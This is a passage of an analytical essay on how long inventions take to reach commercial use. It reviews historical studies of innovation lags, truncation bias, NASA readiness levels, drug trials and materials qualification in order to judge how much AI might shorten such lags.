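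### Lynn's 20 innovations

The figures appeared in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), a report by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Congress set up the commission in 1964, when many Americans worried that machines would cause lasting unemployment. Frank Lynn contributed a study of 20 major innovations whose commercial development began between 1885 and 1950.

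Lynn divided each history into two stages. The *incubation period* begins with a basic discovery and a demonstration that it is technically feasible, and ends when somebody recognizes its commercial potential and commits money to it. *Commercial development* runs from that point until the product or process goes on the market. The table gives the average length of each stage in years.

| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
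|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The total lag fell by 23 years, and shorter incubation accounts for 21 of them. Commercial development took seven years at the start of the century and five after the war. So the lag shortened mainly because companies decided sooner to start developing a product.

Enos counted only from the conception of a product. Some of the shortening in Lynn's averages may therefore have happened in the earlier period between a discovery and an idea for using it, which is not part of the invention-to-innovation lag.

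Each period has only about seven of the twenty innovations, so one very slow case could move an average by several years. The averages also depend on the types of innovation in each period. Lynn's consumer innovations took 20 years in total on average, and his industrial ones took 34. Federally funded innovations took 19 years, against 31 for privately funded ones. If the postwar group contained more consumer or government projects, its average would have fallen even if no type of innovation had become quicker. But the mix of consumer and industrial products can explain at most 14 of the 23 years, because the average would have dropped only from 34 years to 20 even if all the early innovations had been industrial and all the postwar ones for consumers.

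The commission did not endorse the studies it had ordered, and it warned that a small number of cases could not be conclusive. It still thought lags had shortened, and noted that productivity growth had also sped up. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. But more inventions or more investment can also speed up productivity growth, even if each invention takes as long as before to reach commercial use.

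Edwin Mansfield gave the commission a more modest estimate based on 12 innovations in four industries, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. They took an average of about 14 years to go from invention to first use, then another one to 15 years to reach half the firms in the industry. He found only a slight and unclear tendency for newer innovations to spread faster.

The commission used these figures much as people now use past lags to forecast AI. It reasoned that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. It concluded that most discoveries that would matter to the economy by 1976 were already in a readily identifiable stage of commercial development.

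### Inventions that are still waiting

The researcher in the 1940 example underestimated the average lag because the slow products had not yet gone on sale. Statisticians call this problem truncation, and it can also create a false trend.

Suppose people invent four products every year, which take 5, 10, 20 and 45 years to reach the market. The true average lag is always 20 years. A researcher collects cases at the end of 2000 and sorts them by year of invention.

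| Year of invention | Lags of products on sale by the end of 2000 | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5, 10, 20, 45 | 20 |
| 1970 | 5, 10, 20 | 11.7 |
| 1990 | 5, 10 | 7.5 |

The researcher would report that lags had fallen by more than 60 percent in 40 years, although nothing had changed.

Sorting products by the year they were first sold avoids the error. The products first sold in 2000 were invented in 1995, 1990, 1980 and 1955, and their average lag is 20 years, the same as in any other year. But this works only if the researcher looks back far enough. A researcher who collected only inventions made since 1950 would find an average lag of 7.5 years for products first sold in 1960, because the two slower products, invented in 1940 and 1915, would be left out. The average for products first sold in 2000 would still be 20 years, so lags would seem to have lengthened.

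Growth in the number of inventions has a smaller effect. If the number of products invented each year doubled every 20 years, recent inventions would always outnumber old ones, and the products sold in any one year would have an average lag of 13.6 years. That average would be the same every year, so steady growth creates no trend, although a sudden burst of invention would.

Measuring every invention over the same length of time, as with the ten-year share in the 1940 example, also avoids the error. Two of the four products conceived in each of 1950, 1970 and 1990 went on sale within ten years.

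Lynn's averages probably avoid the simplest form of this error. His first period starts in 1885, the year commercial development began on the earliest innovations in his sample, so he seems to have grouped innovations by that date, not by date of discovery. The postwar average could then include discoveries of any age. However, a postwar innovation had less than 20 years to reach the market and become known as a major one, so the postwar sample favors quick successes.

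### Klein's lists, sorted two ways

Klein concluded in 1977 that major innovations took 10 to 25 years, and that this had not changed much and seemed unlikely to. He rejected the popular idea that technological progress was accelerating. Battelle's researchers had earlier studied nine innovations and saw no evidence that lags were getting shorter. The three innovations completed since 1960 had an average lag of 19 years, compared with 18 for all nine.

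Klein did not test his claim by sorting his own lists by date, and the result of doing so depends on which date one uses. The table compares the first ten chemical inventions with the last ten, the first six of Battelle's innovations with the last three, and the first four Monsanto projects with the last three. In the table, "sale" means Klein's date of commercial success.

| Average lag in years | Earlier inventions | Later inventions | Earlier sales | Later sales |
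|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical inventions (20) | 12.3 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 12.0 |
| Battelle's innovations (9) | 22.2 | 10.3 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Monsanto projects (7) | 14.5 | 8.7 | 14.5 | 8.7 |

The chemical lags shrink by more than four years when sorted by date of invention and grow by almost four when sorted by date of sale. Part of the growth arises because the list's oldest invention, a process for hardening liquid fats, dates from 1902. That process succeeded in 1909, and no product on the list that succeeded that year could have had a lag of more than seven years. Battelle's list has a similar limit at its later end. Its researchers published in 1973, so an innovation conceived in 1951 could have a lag of at most 22 years, while the heart pacemaker had taken 32.

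Most of the apparent fall in lags disappears when every chemical invention is given the same amount of time to succeed. Klein took his case histories from the 1969 edition of *The Sources of Invention*, and the newest invention, the fiber Orlon, dates from 1942, so each had at least 27 years. Only silicones took longer than that. Grouped by date of invention, the remaining inventions have average lags of 9.3 years for the earlier group and 7.9 for the later one. That difference is too small to mean much, because the groups have only nine and ten inventions and their lags range from three to 17 years.

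The same treatment does not help with the other two lists. Setting a limit of 22 years for Battelle's innovations removes the pacemaker and hybrid corn and leaves averages of 19 years for four earlier innovations and ten for three later ones. The Monsanto lags fell whichever date one uses, but the list has only seven projects, all from one company, and two of the three later ones were AstroTurf for stadiums and for doormats. Klein's lists are therefore too small and uneven to support either his claim that lags had not changed or the opposite claim.

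The innovations dated by Gellman Research Associates are a better test of the invention-to-innovation lag. The firm chose them by when they reached the market, and since one lag was 81 years, it apparently did not stop tracing them back at a fixed date. Truncation therefore cannot easily explain why the average American lag fell by about a quarter between 1953–1962 and 1963–1973. The three European groups are too small to disprove the American result, but none had a comparable fall, and a worldwide shortening should have appeared in at least one of them.

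### From university research to products and patents

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, measured a longer interval, from a university research finding to the first sale or use of something that relied on it. He asked research executives at 76 large American firms in seven industries about the new products and processes their firms introduced from 1975 to 1985. About 11 percent of the products and 9 percent of the processes would have come at least a year later, or not at all, without recent academic research. The average lag for these was 7.0 years. When an innovation needed several findings, he counted from the last one, so his result is compatible with the 20 or 30 years that TRACES found between basic research and a product.

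Average lags by industry ranged from 4.2 years for scientific instruments to 9.8 for metals. Information processing, the industry closest to AI, had a lag of 7.0 years, the same as the overall average.

Mansfield defined "recent" research as work from the 15 years before the innovation. If firms had drawn equally on findings of every age up to 15 years, the average lag would be 7.5 years, however many older findings they also used, so an average of about seven years partly reflects this limit. Mansfield found some reassurance in Gellman's data, which allowed lags longer than 15 years. In those data, innovations that came from academic research and reached the market between 1953 and 1973 had an average lag of 7.2 years. If the two figures are comparable, the lag did not change between the 1960s and the early 1980s, but Mansfield cautioned that the samples differed in several ways, including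 the industries they covered.

Mansfield's 1998 update, which has the same main title, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994, keeping the 15-year limit but replacing the oil industry with machinery. A summary of the update on AcaWiki, a website that collects notes on academic papers, reports that the lag had decreased significantly but does not give the size of the decrease. Truncation should not have caused this decrease, because Mansfield chose innovations by the date they came to market and applied the same limit both times.

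A change in the sample of firms might have caused it, however. In his first survey, Mansfield estimated that a firm's average lag grew by 0.38 years for every additional billion dollars of sales, so a firm with sales of $10 billion would take about three and a half years longer than one with sales of $1 billion. A second sample with somewhat smaller firms, or fewer from the slow metals industry, would have a shorter average lag even if no firm had become faster.

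Mansfield's seven years can't be treated as the next figure in Lynn's series of 37, 24 and 14 years, because the two measured lags differently. Lynn counted from the basic discovery, however old it was, whereas Mansfield counted from the last academic finding and excluded anything older than 15 years. Applying Mansfield's rules to Lynn's earliest innovations would have removed many of the long waits that make Lynn's series fall so steeply.

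The clearest evidence of a lengthening lag comes from energy. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) divides energy innovation into producing knowledge, turning it into working technology, and bringing that technology to market. It measures the middle step by comparing the dates of scientific papers with those of the patents that used their findings. For clean energy technologies, the average lag rose from about five years in the 1980s to about eight. The paper also found that clean technologies depended more on science than dirty ones did.

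A patent is closer to an invention than to a sale, so this lag mostly comes before the one that Enos measured. A clean energy technology could take three years longer to reach a patent and then go on sale just as fast as before. Part of the rise may also be an artifact of the data. If a database covers older papers poorly, an early patent can be matched only with papers published not long before it, and its lag looks short, as with the chemical products of 1909. Coverage would have to be very poor to account for a rise of 60 percent.

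*The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Ramberg 2017) describes a study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked nearly five million US patents to 32 million scientific papers. On average, about six years passed between a paper and the application for a patent that cited it directly. Papers linked to a patent only through other papers usually led to one within 20 years. These averages combine patents from 1976 to 2015, so they cannot show whether lags shortened or lengthened, but they suggest that clean energy went from slightly faster than usual to slower.

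### How soon rivals arrive

The lag that shortened most was the time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of competitors. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured this lag for 46 major new products in the United States. It averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

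Because this comparison groups products by when the interval began, truncation could affect it. A product that came out in 1980 and had no rival for 33 years would still have been alone in its market when Agarwal and Gort published. A rough calculation shows how much of the fall this could explain. Suppose that the true average was still 33 years, that new products appeared evenly from 1967 to 1986, and that the records stopped at the end of 1986, which is the worst case. Suppose also that a product without a rival was equally likely to gain one in any year, so the waits followed an exponential distribution. About a quarter of the products would have had a rival by the end of 1986, after an average wait of about six years.

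The reported average is 3.4 years, so truncation cannot explain the whole fall even under these extreme assumptions, though it may have made the recent figure somewhat too low. Agarwal and Gort also describe the decline as systematic over the century, and products from its first half had decades to attract competitors. This is the only interval that still clearly shows a downward trend after correcting for truncation.

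Competitors can increase supply, lower prices and serve customers whom the first seller ignored, so their earlier arrival may shorten the diffusion lag. Lynn found that new technologies spread through the economy considerably faster between the world wars than earlier in the century, but only slightly faster again after 1945, even though rivals kept arriving sooner. Mansfield found little trend in the speed of diffusion among 12 innovations. Quick imitation by other sellers evidently does not guarantee quick adoption by buyers, though studies of households and countries have found clearer signs of faster adoption.

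Someone who applies mid-century lags to AI methods that nobody has invented yet could reasonably shorten them by a quarter, based on the American innovations of the 1950s and 1960s. Extending Lynn's series would justify a much larger cut. His total lag fell by nearly 40 percent from each period to the next, and at that rate it would have reached about three years by the early twenty-first century. That would require both stages to keep shrinking, but in Lynn's figures commercial development alone still took five years after the war, only two fewer than at the start of the century.

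## Which stages take up the time

Showing how much of the lag a computer program would avoid requires at least five stages, not Lynn's two. *Research* establishes that an idea works, *engineering* turns it into a reliable product, and *scale-up* takes it to commercial volume. *Approval* is the testing that a regulator or cautious customer demands, and *market entry* is finding, training and supplying the first customers. People who expect AI to reach commercial use quickly assume it will save a lot of time in scale-up and approval, so their forecast depends on how many years those two stages usually take.

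### Bright's eight stages

James Bright, who counted xerography's lag from 1934, drew finer lines. Klein sets out his eight stages:

1. A scientific suggestion or discovery, or somebody's recognition of a need
2. A theory or design concept
3. A laboratory experiment that confirms the theory or concept
4. A laboratory model of the thing in its intended use
5. A field trial or full-scale trial
6. Commercial introduction
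7. Widespread adoption, Klein's point of commercial success
8. Proliferation, as people put the product or its principle to new uses

Radar reached the last stage when police cars and private boats began to carry it and when engineers used its microwaves to cook food.

On this scale, Enos's lags for his 35 products run from roughly stage 2 to stage 6. Klein meant his to include stage 7, which covers the start of volume production, a step he considered one of the most treacherous. He also thought that a manager who takes on a radical invention at stage 4 should expect to support it for about ten years before it earns significant profits. That would put most of the wait after the laboratory work, but Klein based this rule of thumb on total lags, without dates for the stages in between.

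### The first plant and the improved plant

Enos divided the history of a refining process into two phases, separated by the opening of the first commercial plant. The alpha phase runs from the invention through laboratory and pilot work to that opening, so its length is the invention-to-innovation lag. In the beta phase, firms improve the process by building larger units, borrowing advances from other industries and learning to run the plant better.

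His labor figures show how much the beta phase can matter. In 1913, when the Burton process went into use, cracking enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport took 56 hours of work. By 1922 it took 9.1 hours. The Tube and Tank process, which came into use that year, at first needed 12.3 hours, more than the Burton process it was replacing, although it used less fuel and capital. By 1938 it needed 4.4 hours.

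The beta phase, when a process was improved, lasted nine years for the Burton process, 16 for Tube and Tank and four for Houdry's, so it could take as long as the alpha phase of inventing the process and building the first plant. These lengths partly depend on how soon a better process arrived, because Enos ended each beta phase at that point. A short alpha phase does not shorten the beta phase.

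Agricultural economists divide the time in a similar way. In *Research Lags Revisited*, Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008) distinguish a gestation lag, before research affects farm output, from an adoption lag, during which the effect builds to its peak. They argue that many researchers underestimate the total lag.

### What imitators can skip

Lists of stages leave out the years when nobody is working on the invention. Enos reports that most of the development of the Fluid process took place in the last five years of its 13-year lag. Someone who counted all 13 years as engineering and assumed that AI would halve the engineering time would overstate the time saved, because most of those years were spent waiting.

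An accurate breakdown requires timing the work itself. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, observed that outside a few areas, economists had little or no information on how long each activity took or how much time a firm could save by spending more. A decade later, Mansfield's group compared innovators with imitators, using 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States (Mansfield, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*). For each product, they measured the innovator's time from the start of applied research to commercial introduction, and the time a rival needed to bring out a legal imitation. On average, the rival needed about 70 percent as long.

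A rival copying a product already knows that it works, what it does and often a good deal about how it is made. The rival may still have to do some research, and must then write a specification, build a prototype or pilot plant, buy equipment, and start production and marketing. So this knowledge saved only about 30 percent of the time on average, which suggests that discovery was the smaller part of an ordinary industrial project. If so, AI that speeds up only the discovery of new methods would shorten only that smaller part.

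Products varied widely around the average. For about half, the rival needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more than all of it. Products that took long to imitate also tended to be expensive to imitate, and Mansfield found that the most expensive cases were often due to practical know-how that patents do not reveal. Fourteen of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so the figures for those are the innovators' own estimates.

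### Twelve NASA technologies

Aerospace has better records of the separate steps, because NASA grades technologies on nine *technology readiness levels*. Level 1 means that somebody has reported the basic principles, level 3 that a critical function works in a proof of concept, level 6 that a prototype works in realistic conditions, and level 9 that the technology has succeeded in actual missions.

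*An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) lists the years that 19 NASA aeronautics technologies spent on each step. The twelve that reached level 9 took 16.3 years on average, with a median of 14.4. The table divides the average into five parts. Its last column leaves out the tiltrotor, the technology behind the V-22 Osprey aircraft. The tiltrotor took 47 years, including 22 going from level 5 to level 6.

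| Part of the scale | Average years | Share of total | Average years without the tiltrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3: basic principles to proof of concept | 3.2 | 20% | 3.1 |
| Levels 3 to 6: proof of concept to realistic prototype | 6.0 | 37% | 4.4 |
| Levels 6 to 7: prototype of the whole system in real conditions | 2.1 | 13% | 1.5 |
| Levels 7 to 8: finished system, qualified by testing | 2.7 | 17% | 3.0 |
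| Levels 8 to 9: proven in service | 2.3 | 14% | 1.5 |
| Total | 16.3 | 100% | 13.5 |

About 56 percent of the time came before level 6 and 44 percent after it, but few individual technologies came close to that split. A method of measuring airflow by tracking particles spent 10 percent of its time after level 6, while an electrical de-icing system spent 75 percent. The quickest of the 12 was the Surface Movement Advisor, software for managing ground traffic at airports, which took 3.4 years in all. The second quickest was not software but the cutting of grooves in runways, which took 4.5 years.

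Klein argued that since innovation has about eight stages, eight years would be a very conservative estimate of the lag. This assumes each stage takes at least a year and starts only after the previous one ends. The NASA scale also has eight steps, and 34 of the 96 steps that these 12 technologies went through took less than a year.

The original researchers interviewed NASA staff about events that were sometimes long past, and smoothed the figures when people could not remember exact times. One technology spent 1.9 years on each of its eight steps, which looks like a remembered total divided by eight. The sample also leaves out abandoned technologies. El-Khoury and Kenley had a much larger set of 582 Army technologies, but it records the dates that contractors and program offices planned, not the dates they achieved.

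A technology that moved quickly through one early step tended to move quickly through the others, up to level 5. The times after level 6 had almost no relation to the early ones. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this may be because the technology changes hands there, passing from a research laboratory to people developing an operational system. Banke reports that many people see level 6 as the point where NASA hands over to industry, though a NASA researcher told him that knowledge passes to industry at every level. If the same pattern held for AI, fast progress in the laboratory would be weak evidence of fast progress afterwards, but 12 technologies are too few to establish the pattern.

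Reaching level 6 did not make the remaining time much easier to predict, either. In El-Khoury and Kenley's data, its standard deviation fell from more than ten years at level 5 to 5.6 years at level 6, but most of that drop was due to the tiltrotor. Without it, the figures are 4.6 and 4.4 years. *Using TRLs to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) allows for such uncertainty in its schedules with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs through a development program many times with randomly chosen durations and records how often it finishes by each date.

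The NASA scale has no level for volume production. A technology can reach level 9 with one aircraft flying successful missions, so these figures mostly omit the years spent scaling up production, which software avoids.

### Stages that overlap

Adding up the lengths of the stages overstates the total time when stages overlap, and many do. Research often continues during engineering, as it did for the Lance missile. Scale-up can also start early. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Innovation and Commercialization of Emerging Technologies* (1995), a report for the US Congress, notes that drug companies often begin building a factory while the drug is still in clinical trials. They risk wasting the factory if the drug fails.

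Other stages have to wait for earlier ones. A field trial needs something to test, and approval requires a design that has mostly stopped changing. A large budget cannot remove this order. When the US government developed atomic weapons, it could run several approaches side by side, but each still had to go through the stages in turn.

When stages overlap, speeding one up brings the finish forward only if it is on what engineers call the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that have to wait for one another. Klein cites a survey of pesticides that the US government registered in 1974 and 1975. They had taken an average of 97 months from discovery to registration, 42 of them between the first application for an experimental registration and full registration. Abolishing registration would have saved less than 42 months, because companies spent some of that time on trials they would have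 wanted anyway.

The hardest stage also differs between industries. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that turning a prototype into a salable product is often the most difficult step. In drugs the main obstacle is the trials, while in electronics it is often scale-up. A chip factory could already cost more than a billion dollars in 1995, and nobody knew in advance how long it would take to produce enough working chips. Software would gain a lot by skipping scale-up, because the gain from skipping a stage depends on how long that stage takes.

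### How much of the lag remains

Suppose, for illustration, that a physical product takes 12 years to reach its first sale and that its stages do not overlap. Suppose also that a software product goes through the same stages except scale-up and approval, and that its engineering takes half as long.

| Stage | Physical product (years) | Software product (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | 2 |
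| Engineering | 4 | 2 |
| Scale-up | 3 | 0 |
| Approval | 1 | 0 |
| Market entry | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

If the year of approval had run alongside scale-up, the physical product would have taken 11 years. The software product would still have taken six, so the saving would have been five years instead of six, and removing approval alone would have saved nothing.

Amdahl's law gives the general rule, written here as the time that remains. If a share *p* of a lag of *L* years goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

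remaining lag = *L* × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In the example, the changes affect eight of the 12 years, so *p* is two thirds, and those eight years shrink to two, so *s* is four. The remaining lag is 12 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 6 years. The lag cannot fall below *L* × (1 − *p*), which is four years here, however large *s* becomes. Instant engineering would save only two more years, and further gains would have to come from research or market entry.

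Even if the affected stages disappear entirely, an average lag of *L* years falls below ten only if *p* exceeds 1 − 10/*L*. That threshold is 26 percent for Enos's 35 products (mean lag 13.6 years), 39 percent for the NASA technologies (16.3) and 45 percent for Battelle's innovations (18.2). The median lag for Enos's products is already below ten years, at eight.

By the NASA figures, software that skipped only qualification and proving in service would save 31 percent of the time and still take 11.3 years. Skipping everything after level 6 would save 44 percent and leave 9.2 years, but that is optimistic, because a program also has to work in real conditions before anyone relies on it. Software that went through the three steps after level 6 instead of skipping them would have to do so more than nine times faster to bring the total below ten years. Halving the time for every step after the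 proof of concept would shorten the lag about as much, to 9.8 years.

These results depend heavily on one aircraft, the tiltrotor. Without it, the average falls to 13.5 years, and skipping only the last two steps lowers it further to 9.0.

Even if the average lag fell below ten years, some lags would still be long. If each of Enos's 35 products had taken half as long, like the software product in the example, six would still have taken ten years or more, including the fluorescent lamp at nearly 40 years and the gyro-compass at 28.

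## Approval and physical testing in drugs, materials and energy

That example allowed one year for approval and three for scale-up. Drug companies spend about ten years on human trials and review alone, but much of the wait comes before anyone has a drug to test. Drugs therefore only partly support the idea that testing and approval cause the longest lags.

### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. According to *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*, researchers check that acting on the target would help patients, look for a compound that acts on it, and improve the compound until it is worth developing. They then test it on animals and ask the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test it on people. Phase I trials check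 mainly for safety in a small group, phase II trials look for a benefit and a suitable dose, and phase III trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group.

Drug discovery took about six years, according to industry figures from the 1990s in a University of Cambridge lecture, *Pharma. R&D*. The other durations in the table are averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

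| Step | Average length (years) |
|---|---|
| Discovery | about 6 |
| Phase I | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 |
| Phase I to approval | 10.5 |

Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. For the same decade, BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, put a phase I drug's chance of approval at 7.9 percent.

*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) examined 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 and found a median of 8.3 years from first human trial to approval. Part of the difference between 8.3 and 10.5 years is probably that the first is a median and the second is a mean, since a few drugs that took more than 20 years raise the mean.

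Review takes up only an eighth of the 10.5 years, so a regulator that decided overnight would save little more than a year. The evidence that regulators require has a larger effect on the total time. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Brown and colleagues estimated that this cut about three years from development. Priority review, which only speeds up the FDA's review, shortened that review by 103 days and had no clear effect on the total time. The three-year estimate may be somewhat too high, because the FDA reserves accelerated approval for serious diseases, and some of those drugs might have been developed quickly anyway.

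Companies also get faster with practice. Vertex Pharmaceuticals took 1,043 days to bring its fourth cystic fibrosis treatment from first human trial to approval, after spending more than 2,000 days on each of the earlier ones.

The average time from making a new drug compound to selling it rose from 7.9 years in 1960 to between 9 and 12 in 1990, according to *Role of pharmacogenomics in drug discovery and development*, which attributes the rise to complex trials and rigid regulations. In 1962 the United States began requiring proof that a drug worked, in addition to proof that it was safe. Stricter rules may therefore have added roughly one to four years to drug development.

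### Forty years of science before approval

McNamee and Ledley (2017), in *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, started the clock much earlier than a drug's first trial. They collected 138 cancer drugs and 16 technologies behind such drugs, including monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that attach to a chosen target. They measured the growth of each technology by counting papers. If *N* is the number of papers published up to year *t*, they fitted the curve

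log *N* = *L* / (1 + e^(−(*mt* + *b*))),

where *L* is the level at which log *N* stops rising, and *m* and *b* set the steepness and the date. The curve is shaped like an S. They called a technology *initiated* at the point where the curve bends upward most sharply, and *established* where it bends downward most sharply.

On any curve of this form, the initiation and establishment points fall where log *N* has reached 21 percent and 79 percent of its limit. A field that will eventually have 100,000 papers is therefore initiated at about 11 papers and established at about 8,800. McNamee and Ledley thus start measuring time when only a handful of people are working on the subject.

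Of the 138 drugs, 73 were biological products, such as antibodies, or small molecules that chemists had designed to act on a known target. They were first approved an average of 44 years after the technology was initiated and 14 years after it was established. Only ten of the 73 were approved before the technology was established.

The other 65 were *phenotypic* drugs, which researchers found by screening compounds for a useful effect, often before anyone knew how they worked. These averaged 34 years from initiation, and 44 were approved before the technology was established. One passage in the paper reverses the two groups' averages, but the counts fit only the reading given here.

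McNamee and Ledley used these dates to ask whether science or regulation causes more of the delay. For cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006, they found an average of 41 years from initiation to approval, of which trials and review took the last seven, or 17 percent. Shortening the other 34 years by a tenth would save 3.4 years, compared with 0.7 years for trials and review.

But the same drugs won approval only nine years, on average, after their technology was established, and trials and review took seven of those years. Testing therefore accounts for most of the delay once the science is mature, but only a small part of the delay measured from a field's first papers.

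McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, repeated the analysis for drugs of every kind that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. Of these 138 drugs, 102 had targets whose research fitted the curve. The median time from initiation to approval was 36 years, including eight years from the first trial. Trials averaged 8.5 years if they began after research on the target was established, and 11.5 years if they began earlier. Some of what looks like regulatory delay may therefore result from immature science.

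Neither paper proves that a field's maturity leads to successful drugs. Both cover only drugs that succeeded, and McNamee and colleagues do not know how many failed because the science was too young. McNamee and Ledley also acknowledge that research might slow down because a drug is nearly ready, which would reverse cause and effect. The method can date a field's maturity only after growth in its publications has slowed. The number of papers on three of the 16 cancer technologies, including synthetic biology, was still growing exponentially, so the method could not date their maturity. For the same reason, it cannot show how mature AI is while the number of AI papers doubles every two years.

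### Where the clock starts for a drug

Enos counted from the first conception of something close to the commercial product. For a drug, the first patent filing is a fair substitute. London's Institute of Cancer Research found that the most innovative cancer drugs took 3.2 years longer than the least innovative to go from patent filing to use in Britain's National Health Service. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the most innovative took 14.3 years, so the least innovative took about 11. Trials and review take eight to ten years, more than half of the lag measured this way. The introduction to *Trends in clinical development timeframes for antiviral drugs launched in the UK* gives a similar estimate for the whole path from discovery to approval.

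Biomedical research is also slow before a patent is filed. *Discovery Process* (Kordal, Cahoy and colleagues, 2016) traced the government grants behind patents issued to the University of California in 2012. Research funded by the National Institutes of Health had run for a median of 11.3 years before the patent filing, compared with 5.5 years for research funded by the National Science Foundation, which supports mostly non-medical science. These years came before regulators required anything. The figures may be somewhat too high, since a grant can fund years of other work before it leads to the patented idea.

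People often say that health research takes 17 years to change medical practice. Phipps, in *17 years from research to impact*, compared that figure with 264 case studies that Hong Kong's universities submitted for assessment in 2020. The average for the health subjects was 14 years. Clinical medicine averaged 12.2 years, and philosophy, which has no trials, averaged 16.5. These averages are rough because there were only about six cases per subject and a limit on how old the research could be, but they suggest that long lags can occur without regulatory approval.

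### The COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines were authorized much faster than most medicines, as governments and companies did everything they could to shorten testing. According to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, the BioNTech/Pfizer and Janssen vaccines each took eight months from the start of clinical development to authorization in the European Union. The median for infectious-disease medicines over a ten-year period was 7.3 years, about 11 times as long. The slowest, the antibiotic oritavancin, took 223 months, partly because its makers had to change the manufacturing process several times.

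Developers of COVID-19 vaccines ran all three phases of trials but overlapped them, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. They risked losing that money, but it meant that most of the work of scaling up production didn't delay the rollout.

The pandemic also sped up testing, because a vaccine trial has to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease. By November 2020, 162 people in the placebo group of the BioNTech/Pfizer trial had fallen ill, against eight in the vaccinated group, which was about the same size, for an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. If the virus had been spreading a tenth as fast, the companies would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long, whatever the regulators did.

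Regulators also let some of the testing happen after release. The EU gave Covid-19 vaccines conditional authorization and required their makers to keep collecting data. Doctors noticed the rare blood clots linked to the Janssen vaccine only after millions of people had received it.

The science behind the BioNTech/Pfizer vaccine was done before its trials began. In 1990 researchers first got cells in living mice to make a protein from injected messenger RNA, the molecule the vaccine uses. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a chemical change that stops the immune system from attacking the RNA. The tiny fat particles that carry the RNA into cells reached the market in another drug in 2018, and work on MERS, a related coronavirus, had shown how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. Counting from 1990, the vaccine took 30 years, and the trials were about 2 percent of that.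 If the trials had taken the usual 7.3 years, the total would have been about 37 years.

Urgency shortened the testing of a COVID-19 vaccine because a good candidate was available within weeks. By contrast, there is still no HIV vaccine, although scientists identified the virus in the early 1980s and researchers have had plenty of money and run several large trials.

### Qualifying a new material

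A company can sell a new alloy or composite without a permit, but an aircraft builder cannot rely on it before *qualification*, the testing that establishes how weak the weakest pieces from a factory might be. Aircraft engineers commonly design to a strength that, with 95 percent confidence, at least 90 percent of pieces will exceed. For parts whose failure could bring down the aircraft, they require at least 99 percent of pieces to exceed it, with the same confidence.

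These percentages determine how much testing is needed. If 90 percent of pieces are stronger than some value, the chance that *n* pieces picked at random are all stronger is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 29. So an engineer who breaks 29 pieces can take the strength of the weakest as the design value. For 99 percent, the same reasoning requires 299 pieces. Engineers who know the shape of the strength distribution can test fewer, but they have to repeat the tests for several batches, temperatures and directions of load. They may have to redo many of these tests if the manufacturer later changes the process.

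More testing machines can shorten this work, but they do little to speed up tests of aging. Metal in a boiler or turbine stretches slowly under heat and load, and engineers often design such parts to last 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years. Even if they trust predictions up to three times as long as their longest test, that test has to run for almost four years. Tests at higher temperatures finish sooner, but they may cause a kind of failure that would never happen in service.

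The US government's Materials Genome Initiative, which began in 2011, estimated that a new class of materials usually takes 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use, and aimed to halve that time. This is a round estimate for the whole process and does not separate out the time spent on qualification.

### Thirteen energy and consumer technologies

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, measured both the invention-to-innovation lag and the diffusion lag. They found 13 technologies with good dates in the literature. They dated invention by the first laboratory test of a prototype, and market introduction by the first commercial sale or, for power generation, the first commercial unit supplying the grid. They counted a technology as widespread when the number in use first reached 20 percent of its peak.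 Cars in the United States, for example, became widespread in 1954, when their number passed a fifth of its 2014 peak of 258 million. They mostly used data from countries that adopted a technology early, such as Denmark for wind power.

The table gives the median number of years for each stage. The medians in a row may not add up, because each can come from a different technology.

| Group | Number | Invention to market | Market to widespread use | Total |
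|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 4 | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| Consumer products and energy use | 9 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| All | 13 | 18 | 18 | 32 |

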